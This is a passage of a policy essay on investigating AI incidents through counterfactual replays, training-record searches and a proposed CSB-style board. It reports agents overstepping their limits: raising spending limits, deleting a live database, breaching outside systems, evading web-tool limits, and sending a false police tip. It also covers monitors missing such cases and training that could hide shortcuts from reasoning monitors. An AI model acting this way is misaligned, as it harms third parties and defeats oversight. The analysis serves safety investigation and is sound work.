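Even with a complete transcript, investigators cannot determine what caused an agent's action. If an agent makes a mistake after a long conversation, the length may have confused it, or the task may have been hard, which could explain both the mistake and the length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the transcript is not enough to tell which explanation is right. They propose restoring the situation as it was just before the mistake, changing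 only the history shown to the agent, and letting it continue.

### Listing the possible causes

Before running replays, an investigator needs to know which conditions are worth changing. In an invented case, an AI agent that pays a firm's suppliers raises its own spending limit one evening to settle an overdue invoice, which turns out to be a duplicate. Its standing instructions include "Leave no invoice unpaid at the end of the day." The framework of Ezell and colleagues has three types of causal factor, which could apply here as follows.

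| Type of factor | What it covers | Possible factor in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The sentence about unpaid invoices, or training that rewarded finishing over asking |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | Permission for the agent to change its own limit |
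| Cognitive | An error in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | Failure to notice that the firm had already paid |

"Cognitive" here describes an observable error and does not imply a humanlike mind. These errors arise from the system and its context, and they come last in the chain, shortly before the harm. They are therefore close to what the CSB would call an immediate cause, and investigators who find that the agent misunderstood its task should ask why.

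Ezell and colleagues took inspiration for their framework from an aviation method that includes organisational influences and poor supervision, but their own categories stop at the design of the AI system and the conditions of its use. Applied to Texas City, the framework would cover the faulty level transmitter but have no obvious place for the budget cuts that left it unrepaired. An AI incident board would need to add a category for management.

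A fault tree shows how the possible causes combine. It resembles the CSB's logic trees but marks each junction "and" if all the conditions below are necessary, or "or" if any one is enough. The duplicate payment happened because the agent raised its limit, the payment system accepted the change and nobody checked the invoice. These conditions sit under an "and", since removing any of them would have prevented the payment. Sidhu and colleagues mention that Simon Mylius demonstrated the method on AI incidents in 2024, using language models to suggest causes from incident reports. This produces hypotheses quickly, but the quality of the reports limits the quality of the suggestions.

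Engineers also use fault trees to estimate how likely an accident is, by multiplying the probabilities of conditions that must occur together. The estimate can be much too low if the conditions share a cause. In a fictional accident described by Winfield and colleagues, an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot had four ways to detect the fall, and all of them failed. Multiplying four small probabilities would make this seem extremely unlikely, but three of the four depended on the same faulty connection to a communications hub in the home. AI developers could make the same mistake when using one copy of a model to check another's work, since both copies may overlook the same thing.

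Winfield and colleagues work backwards through their case using a related method, why-because analysis, which tests each causal link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. This test works well for a broken connection, which has a definite effect. An AI model may respond differently each time it faces the same situation, so an investigator often has to ask how much a condition changed the chance of a harmful action.

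### Replaying the incident

Suppose the investigator replays the invented case 200 times with the original instructions, and the agent raises its limit in 12 of them. In another 200 replays that omit only the sentence about unpaid invoices, it does so once. If the sentence made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about three times in a thousand. The investigator can be fairly confident that the sentence made the action more likely in the conditions tested.

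The size of the effect is less certain, because one more event in the second batch would have cut the ratio of the two rates from twelve to six. The replays also cannot establish that the sentence caused this particular incident. If the sentence never discourages the action, about 11 in 12 such actions would not have happened without it, but the real one could have been among those that would have happened anyway.

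The replays also do not show that the sentence was the root cause. The agent left its limit alone in 188 of the 200 runs that included the sentence. The replays do not explain why somebody wrote it, why the model did not stop and ask, or why a payment agent could change its own limit. Removing that permission would have stopped the agent from raising the limit regardless of its instructions, so it would be a better recommendation than rewording them.

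Wang and colleagues have run such experiments on real incidents. With the help of AI agents, they built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents, almost all with a matching control that lacked only the condition given as the cause in the incident report. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. When Wang and colleagues recreated this setup, current models wiped the live records in about half the runs, but in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database instead. Across all the replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs, compared with at most 1 percent in the controls.

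This is good evidence that the conditions blamed in many reports can cause such harm today. It does not prove that they caused the original incidents, because the researchers did not have the companies' logs and rarely knew which model was involved. In 12 replications, no model caused the reported harm, even after repeated adjustments. Most of those reports described the harmful step but little of what led up to it. An AI incident board with the original logs would not have to guess as much.

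The researchers also changed one thing at a time in cases that the models repeated often. They added a short note to the output of the agent's tools and varied the note's content.

| Note added | Runs that ended in harm (range across five models) |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 83–98% |
| The hazard | 58–82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

The neutral text controls for the possibility that any interruption would have helped by making the agent reconsider. The results suggest that the agents often failed to connect a fact with its consequences. In the Replit case, the most effective kind of note was a warning that running the tests would delete the live database.

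Investigators can replay part of an incident even when the whole is too complex to rebuild. The Hugging Face breach began when agents with impossible tasks started asking one another for help through a shared software service. Wang and colleagues put 70 agents on an isolated network and withheld a key that 35 of them needed. When the configuration listed a message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other agents. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so it does not isolate the rule's effect. The researchers could not recreate the break-out that followed in the real incident, because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

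Replays can also agree with one another and still all differ from the original event if the saved starting point is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated workplace in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies in each of 24 situations. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in nine situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved copy had left out the current position in a sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original. The experiment used a fixed script in place of an AI model, and the final outcome was the same in every case, so it does not show that such errors would mislead an investigator.

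Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers. An investigator would then have to compare rates over many runs. Editing the agent's transcript also doesn't change the environment it acted in. If an agent has deleted a file, removing the deletion from the transcript does not bring the file back, so the replay tests a situation that never existed.

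Some researchers replay individual steps of a task to find where it went wrong. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that makes the model choose again at one step and measures how the outcomes change, though Shah has validated it only on artificial cases with known causes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that a change that prevents a failure does not necessarily identify the failure's earliest cause.

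The cost of an investigation varies widely. Wang and colleagues spent an average of $3.28 to build each replication, while METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, equal to nearly 3 percent of the CSB's annual budget, to analyse the Hugging Face breach. Investigators also need better access than ordinary customers get. When Wang and colleagues tried their replications on a newer Anthropic model, its safety filter blocked 30 of them, and METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI lifted them.

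### Causes in training

If replays show that a model tends to take a harmful action, the next step is to find where the tendency came from. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspect data or rewards. For a leading model, that could cost about as much as the original training, and the new model might differ in other ways too. A cheaper approach is to search the training records for the point at which the behaviour became common.

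After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI looked for causes in the model's training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly tried to find hidden files and probe the systems around them. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which the company says "may have contributed" to what the model did later. It also believes that agents learned to communicate without permission because other training had taught them to work in teams. Even with access to its own training records and staff, OpenAI described these links only as possibilities. METR's agreement with the company excluded causes in training from the independent inquiry.

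The GPT-4o case shows why it is hard to trace a model's behavior to its training. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and concluded that together they might have made the model flattering. Chemical investigators also deal with combinations of causes, but they can use well-tested scientific laws, for example to estimate what pressure a cast iron valve will withstand. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate from a model's training data and rewards how it will behave when it cannot finish a task.

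One of two kinds of research aimed at narrowing this gap is training-data tracing, which estimates which examples did most to make a particular output likely, without retraining the model. It could lead an investigator to a suspicious batch of documents. But the results are estimates, and a general habit such as persistence may come from a very large number of examples, each with a tiny effect.

Interpretability researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the behaviour changes. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp observe, this follows the same principle as a replay, because finding a pattern does not show that it had an effect. A successful experiment can help explain what happened inside the model when it acted, such as whether it had registered a warning, but not which part of training created the pattern.

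In 2026, these techniques are better suited to suggesting causes than to proving them. OpenAI's published explanation of the Hugging Face breach relies on the agents' written reasoning, actions and outputs, and cites no results from either technique. An AI incident board should use them, but should not base a recommendation on them alone.

### Causes in testing, staffing and release

Other causes lie in ordinary company decisions, which an AI investigator could examine much as the CSB does. In the invented case, the investigator would ask who allowed the payment agent to change its limit, whether anyone had tested it with a duplicate invoice, and how many people were responsible for reading its alerts. If the firm had released the agent before testing was complete, the investigator would ask who set the deadline. The answers would come from emails, budgets and interviews. Sidhu and colleagues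 recommend that companies also keep records of design changes made after release, the risks they had assumed, and how staff could seek approval or raise an alarm.

The Hugging Face breach had causes of this kind. OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in many of its training runs but not in the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July were not aware of the significance of those messages. An investigator does not need to understand a neural network to ask why that information did not reach them.

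Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test that gave them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to the legal news service Out-Law, another possible factor was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. All three conditions were design choices that AISI could change without retraining a model.

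### Does a neural network contain a root cause?

A sceptic could object that searching for a root cause is misguided because a neural network's behaviour comes from the whole network. Training adjusts its billions of numbers together, and none of them is faulty in the way a cracked valve is. On this view, an investigator who names a root cause has merely picked a convenient story.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. Wang and colleagues took 208 runs that had ended in harm, returned to the first harmful step, and reran it with one change at a time, such as a warning or a less urgent request. In 118 runs, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, several different changes each did so. In 42 others, the model kept taking the harmful step whatever the researchers changed, even when a warning came immediately before it, so the experiments found no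 cause outside the model for those runs.

But a root cause can be a flaw in design or management rather than a faulty part, and most of the CSB's useful findings concern such flaws. At Clairton, investigators could see that the control rooms were too close to the gas pipes without a theory of why iron is brittle. The same approach works for AI. In one of Wang and colleagues' replications, a tool's description changed after a user had approved it, and the new version led the agent to do harm in 15 of 16 runs. When the system checked for changes each time the agent used the tool, there was no harm in 16 runs, although the model was the same.

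OpenAI found an even larger effect after the breach. A model's tendency to attack computer systems during the same cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result does not show which mattered more, but the company can apply both without knowing that.

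Wang and colleagues also report that differences between the replicated situations explained 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2 percent. This supports looking for causes in the situation around the model. Training could still matter, because the five models were all recent products of leading developers and may behave in many of the same ways. Older or weaker models caused the reported harm in 23 replications where the recent ones never did, which suggests that better training can remove some hazards.

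The objection is strongest when a model actively looks for ways around its restrictions, which physical equipment does not do. Engineers can move a control room out of range of an explosion, but a developer cannot list in advance every way a capable agent might escape a test environment. An investigator could still recommend stronger isolation and better monitoring. But a developer that does not know why training made the model so persistent cannot rule out the same tendency appearing somewhere it has not thought to guard.

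## How well do AI companies investigate themselves?

AI companies can often find the technical cause of an incident faster than an outsider, and several have published frank accounts of what went wrong. These accounts are weaker on the management decisions behind a failure. Each company also chooses which incidents to examine and how much evidence to publish, so readers can rarely tell what it left out.

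Three incidents show how much AI companies' accounts of their own failures vary. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | The new model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger | Grok copied the tone of extremist posts | The model invented a tip and submitted it |
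| Deeper cause given | New training rewards, no test for flattery, and a decision to launch despite testers' unease | A code update that brought back old instructions | Instructions that did not rule out submitting forms |
| Evidence shown | A description of how the company tests and releases updates | The wording of the old instructions | The wording of the tip and parts of the instructions |
| Changes promised | Test for flattery and let behaviour problems block a launch | Remove the old code and publish the new instructions | Suspend live internet access in internal evaluations and change the training |

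### Why OpenAI launched a flattering model

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term user feedback. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called that post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer account that followed within days, which he compared to a good report on a computer outage.

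The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

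OpenAI's explanation goes beyond the technical causes and resembles part of the CSB's account of Texas City. Like BP's injury rate, OpenAI's trial with users measured the wrong thing. It showed whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. A CSB investigator would have gone on to ask who could have delayed the launch and whether a deadline had influenced the decision, and would have wanted to see the test results themselves.

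An outside investigator might also have examined the consequences more closely. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health, but its account is mainly about the model and the release process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) tried to identify the resulting harms and compare the company's statements with its actions, but it had to rely on public reporting. A board with subpoena powers could have demanded users' complaints from OpenAI.

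OpenAI's great advantage was speed. It published its full account one week after releasing the update, while the CSB took two years to publish its report on Texas City. A board would have been too slow to help OpenAI decide whether to withdraw the model, and making the company wait for one would have been foolish.

### What xAI called the root cause

xAI explained Grok's posts within days as well. In its public apology of 12 July 2025, it traced them to a code update that had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and another not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Engineers had run experiments to find which lines were responsible.

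xAI's explanation is plausible, and the lines are public, so anyone can see how they might have encouraged the posts. But xAI called the update "the root cause", and in the CSB's terms it is much closer to the immediate cause. In its apology, xAI did not explain why discarded instructions were still in the code, what testing the update had passed or why Grok kept posting for so many hours.

xAI had also promised improvements only two months before. In May 2025 Grok had raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised stricter review of such changes and a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. In July the instructions changed through a code update instead. An investigator looking at both incidents would have asked whether the new review covered such updates and whether the monitoring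 team was at work that night. Those answers would matter more than the wording of the old instructions, which xAI had already removed.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on random webpages. It reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer.

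Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, and they had not known about it before then, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The department said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to the police.

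The police also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic called 81 days after the tip was submitted, which is closer to three months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the police as criticizing how long the company took to report the incident. The delay was mainly a failure of monitoring if Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time, but a failure to warn if it already knew and waited.

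Two days after the call, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the tip and other cases. The company's models had also exploited software flaws on outside servers, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the public learned from the police that the tip had gone to Philadelphia.

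The CSB's usual questions show where the public record is thin.

| Question | Is there a public answer? |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Yes |
| What instructions did it have? | Largely. They forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms |
| Why could it reach real websites? | Partly. The task used randomly selected webpages, but it is not clear why saved copies would not have done |
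| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes. An Anthropic model had begun filing visa applications on a live government site in May |
| Why did the police learn of it so late? | Partly. Anthropic began searching its records in July with cybersecurity tests, and reached other kinds of task later |
| What should have stopped the form from going out? | Not clearly |
| Who approved the task, and who had to check the records? | No |
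| Did cost, staffing or deadlines play a part? | No |

AI companies have investigated their models well but the organisations around them poorly. The visa applications are the most worrying part because they resemble the missed warnings at Texas City, where operators had overfilled the tower in earlier startups and nobody had investigated. Anthropic's models were submitting real forms in May, two months before the Philadelphia tip, and did so again in August. If somebody had noticed in May, a rule against submitting forms might have prevented both later incidents.

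Anthropic's general explanation also fits this case badly. The company attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. That describes the visa applications well, because the practice form had failed to load. But nothing seems to have blocked the model in Philadelphia, which had to make up a task for a page with a tip form on it and did so. Training the model to stop at obstacles might not have prevented this, but giving it a list of permitted actions instead of a list of forbidden ones probably would have.

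Anthropic did consider the instructions, and thought that clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have avoided some of the failures. It added that users give models ambiguous tasks every day and that training has to prepare models for them. It also turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This removes the hazard while access is off, whatever caused the failures.

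Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes an earlier safeguard, an automatic blocker that acts when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because the model there had internet access by design. Companies tend to guard against the last incident, as California did with its refinery rules. An investigator who asks about the wider conditions behind an incident can sometimes correct for this.

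Other developers also commonly run public web-search tests on the live internet, partly because a realistic copy is hard to build and partly to compare scores. Anthropic can suspend the practice only for itself, but a board could have sent a recommendation to the people who design the tests, much as the CSB sent one about trailers to API after dealing with BP.

### When the first explanation is wrong

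Anthropic has also shown that a company can correct itself. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems in three incidents during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated.

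In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and admitted that the company had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

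The new account was more embarrassing for Anthropic than the old one, because it blamed a flaw in a model rather than a contractor's mistake, and that makes it more credible. Anthropic also published the full transcript so that others could check the analysis. It replaced its first explanation after about six weeks, whereas Microsoft took six months to correct its account of the stolen key.

Preparing for an outside review by METR also exposed a gap in Anthropic's own investigation. The company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling files for METR, which had not yet examined anything. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

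The larger search still depended partly on Anthropic's own technology, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again. But in a separate test, an automated monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An independent investigator could check a sample of the transcripts by other means.

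Anthropic looked for a root cause in training and found no single one, but it did find that newer models showed less biased reasoning and that adding certain training exercises reduced it further. The September account deliberately concentrates on the models. However, the same partner had built all four tests, and Anthropic said the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A CSB-style investigator would therefore have spent at least as much time on how Anthropic checked its partner's work and why a January break-in went unnoticed until August.

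### Mistakes that only the developer could see

Some causes of incidents are invisible from outside even when a company hides nothing. Suppose that during training a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model could then learn to keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

An outside tester who read the model's reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might credit the company with an improvement. To find the cause, somebody would have to compare what the penalty was supposed to cover with what it did cover. A board with access to training records could also do this, but only if it had a reason to look. It probably would not open a case if nobody outside the company had been harmed.

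A developer that found a mistake in its training and published it would let other developers check for the same mistake in theirs. This is the best argument for letting companies investigate themselves, and for a board to avoid making disclosure so unpleasant that they stop doing it. The argument doesn't apply to mistakes that a company would prefer to keep private.

### Access by agreement

METR's work shows how much an outside investigator can examine when a company consents. Its agreement with Anthropic on the four break-ins covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face inquiry were narrower and excluded causes in training. In each case the company helped set the limits of an investigation into itself,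 which BP could not do with the CSB.

Even if a company gives an evaluator wide access to its records, the public may see much less. For example, the company could remove the most informative evidence from the published report on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster.

That would be a serious reason, since details of how to speed up AI research would help the competitors whose haste worries safety researchers. But the same details are commercially valuable, so the company would also have a business reason to remove them. A reader could not tell how much each reason mattered without seeing what the company had removed.

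The exercise would still have some value despite such redactions, because the evaluator could publish its conclusions and tell readers that the strongest evidence was missing. But an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to be given access again may hesitate to criticise it.

A public board would also have to keep secrets, but it would decide which ones. A chemical company has to ask the CSB to keep a trade secret confidential, while a company that voluntarily gives an evaluator access can make control over publication a condition.

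### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to documents is of limited use if staff are afraid to explain them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

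Korbak said he was told that OpenAI had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' joint letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

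The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have legitimate rules about what employees may send the evaluator, and someone can break those rules with good intentions. A company could also use a vague confidentiality policy to punish people who told an evaluator too much. Both explanations may be partly true.

An engineer at OpenAI who read about the case would learn that talking to METR might lead to dismissal, but not which kind of communication to avoid, so the safest course would be to say little. No-blame investigators worry about this reaction, and METR has no legal power to compel testimony or protect a witness's job. Anthropic's agreement at least explicitly allows its employees to share confidential information with METR, though that permission still comes from their employer.

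### Most incidents get no such account

These companies may also make the industry look better than it is, because those that published nothing are left out. Researchers have used public databases of AI incidents to look at what happens more widely.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, concentrating on cases with a recorded public response. It found that accountability did not necessarily increase when a responsible party could be identified. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly. An investigator with a legal remit could choose cases for what can be learned from them, including those whose victims attract little attention.

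*Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan et al., 2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and the organisations using AI rarely reported incidents themselves and took limited corrective action. Poor organisational decisions were a common cause of harm. Even the better company accounts of incidents cover this kind of cause least.

Both studies depend on public information, and the AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage. Journalists may never hear about an unannounced fix, so the true rate of corrective action is probably higher than the rate in the databases. They may also never hear about the incident itself. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records for 81 days without knowing that an AI had written it.

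## Would AI developers change their practice, and what design would help?

Large AI developers would probably carry out most recommendations that were specific and inexpensive, since they already make such changes after their own incidents. They would be slower to follow advice that delayed a release or helped a competitor. An AI incident board would do better if it could demand evidence and written answers. It would also help if a separate agency could turn the board's most important recommendations into rules, a job no US federal agency has now.

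### Who would receive the recommendations?

Each of the CSB's routes to influence has a counterpart in AI, but some are much weaker.

| Recipient | How the CSB reaches its equivalent | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Letters, then public criticism | Probably, for affordable changes |
| Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | No close equivalent | Only for future models |
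| Deployers | Trade associations and standards bodies | Slowly |
| Standards bodies | Requests to revise a published practice | Yes, but companies need not follow the result |
| States | Requests to governors and legislatures | Yes, where a state already has an AI law |
| Federal government | Requests to regulators, which must reply within 180 days | Not until an agency can write AI rules |

There are so few large AI developers that a board could send them all the same recommendation on the same day and publish their replies side by side. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act whose top tier would cover roughly five companies. A shared recommendation would help with changes that no company wants to make alone. For example, when Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, its competitors were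 free to keep it in theirs.

Public criticism may worry an AI developer more than it worried a paint maker in Ohio. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A company that does this has to tell investors about serious risks, and it would be awkward to leave out a published refusal to follow safety advice.

The main doubt is whether developers would act on recommendations that hurt their business. Recipients of CSB recommendations acted fastest on easy requests such as alerts, and adding a test for flattery would be similarly easy for an AI developer. Holding back a model for three months while competitors release theirs would be much harder. The CSB's record offers little guidance on such requests, because an oil company does not lose its market to a rival while it fits a flare to its tower.

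Makers of open-weight models cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use and finds that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial service. But anyone who retrains a downloaded model can remove the controls inside it. Controls on the platform that runs the model can survive retraining, so a board investigating the misuse of an open model should write to cloud companies and model-hosting sites as well as to the maker. That would still not reach people who run the model on their own computers.

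Deployers are the counterpart of the many plants that the CSB never visits. They often control the condition that matters most, such as whether a coding agent can reach a live database. A board could not write to each of them, and lawmakers have yet to settle how much of the responsibility is theirs. In April 2026 Colorado's legislature was still debating how to divide it between developers and deployers, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

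Insurers might reach small deployers better than a federal board could. Hoefer suggests that incident records would show insurers which controls reduce risk, and insurers could then charge firms without those controls more. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices, decades before OSHA brought that private system into workplace law.

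The CSB had some of its widest influence through standards bodies, but an AI standard would have less legal force than one from the American Petroleum Institute, because OSHA requires plants to follow generally accepted engineering practice and no federal rule requires the same of AI developers. Courts might fill part of the gap. Johnson reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy non-profit, told a House hearing on 2 December that human decisions lay behind the recent AI break-ins, and that the law can require operators to take "reasonable care". A published standard could help a court decide what reasonable care means. If Congress copied the rule that keeps the CSB's recommendations out of damages suits, a victim could not use the AI board's own recommendation in such a suit, but could probably use a standard based on it. That is a good reason for a board to send its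 advice to standards bodies as well as to developers.

One small branch of the industry has started to propose standards without being officially asked. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for the answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, they twice returned to the real one.

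Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it as it runs and report fully afterwards. Trajectory's account covered a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, the sort of organisational cause that larger companies tend to leave out. Neely argues that each side was open because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but such pressure depends on the victim noticing the incident, which the Philadelphia police had not done.

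A state can be a good recipient for a board's recommendations if it has a law to amend and an agency to enforce it, as California did for refineries. The federal government is a poorer recipient. Chilson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act against AI companies for deceptive practices. That might cover false claims about safety, but it is poorly suited to a problem like a badly isolated test environment. Federal agencies also buy AI systems, so they could require suppliers to follow the board's recommendations as a condition of their contracts, without waiting for a new rule.

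### Which laws could supply reports or act on findings?

A board needs to hear about incidents, and several governments already require reports or soon will.

| Law or scheme | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
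| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reports within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 days of a death, or 15 days otherwise | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US testing framework | Nothing; it is voluntary | Executive order in June 2026 |

New York's shorter deadline will bring reports sooner, but the law won't cover many more kinds of incident because the final RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Californian officials said the breach of Hugging Face fell short of their threshold, so a similar breach in 2027 might not count in New York either. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE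 Act* (2026).

The EU's deadlines apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU. An American board would not automatically see those reports, so it would need an agreement with the European authorities to receive them.

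A reporting deadline helps little if it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the false Philadelphia tip in late September, more than two months after its model had sent it, and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay in telling the police, but not the much longer delay in detecting the tip. An OpenAI case involved both kinds of delay. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents breached a portal of Services Australia, the country's social services agency, in June, and that the company learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox.

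A board should therefore take reports from victims, employees and the public as well as from developers. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The CSB likewise learned of many accidents from the news before it had a reporting rule.

State laws could also give a recommendation some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for failing to follow it. A developer that accepted a board's recommendation could write the change into its framework, and would then break the law if it quietly dropped the change. Illinois will be the first state to require audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its auditors could check whether the change had been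 made well, which would correct a weakness of the CSB, which decides for itself whether its recommendations have succeeded. The developer would still choose what to put in its framework, so this route depends on the developer accepting the recommendation.

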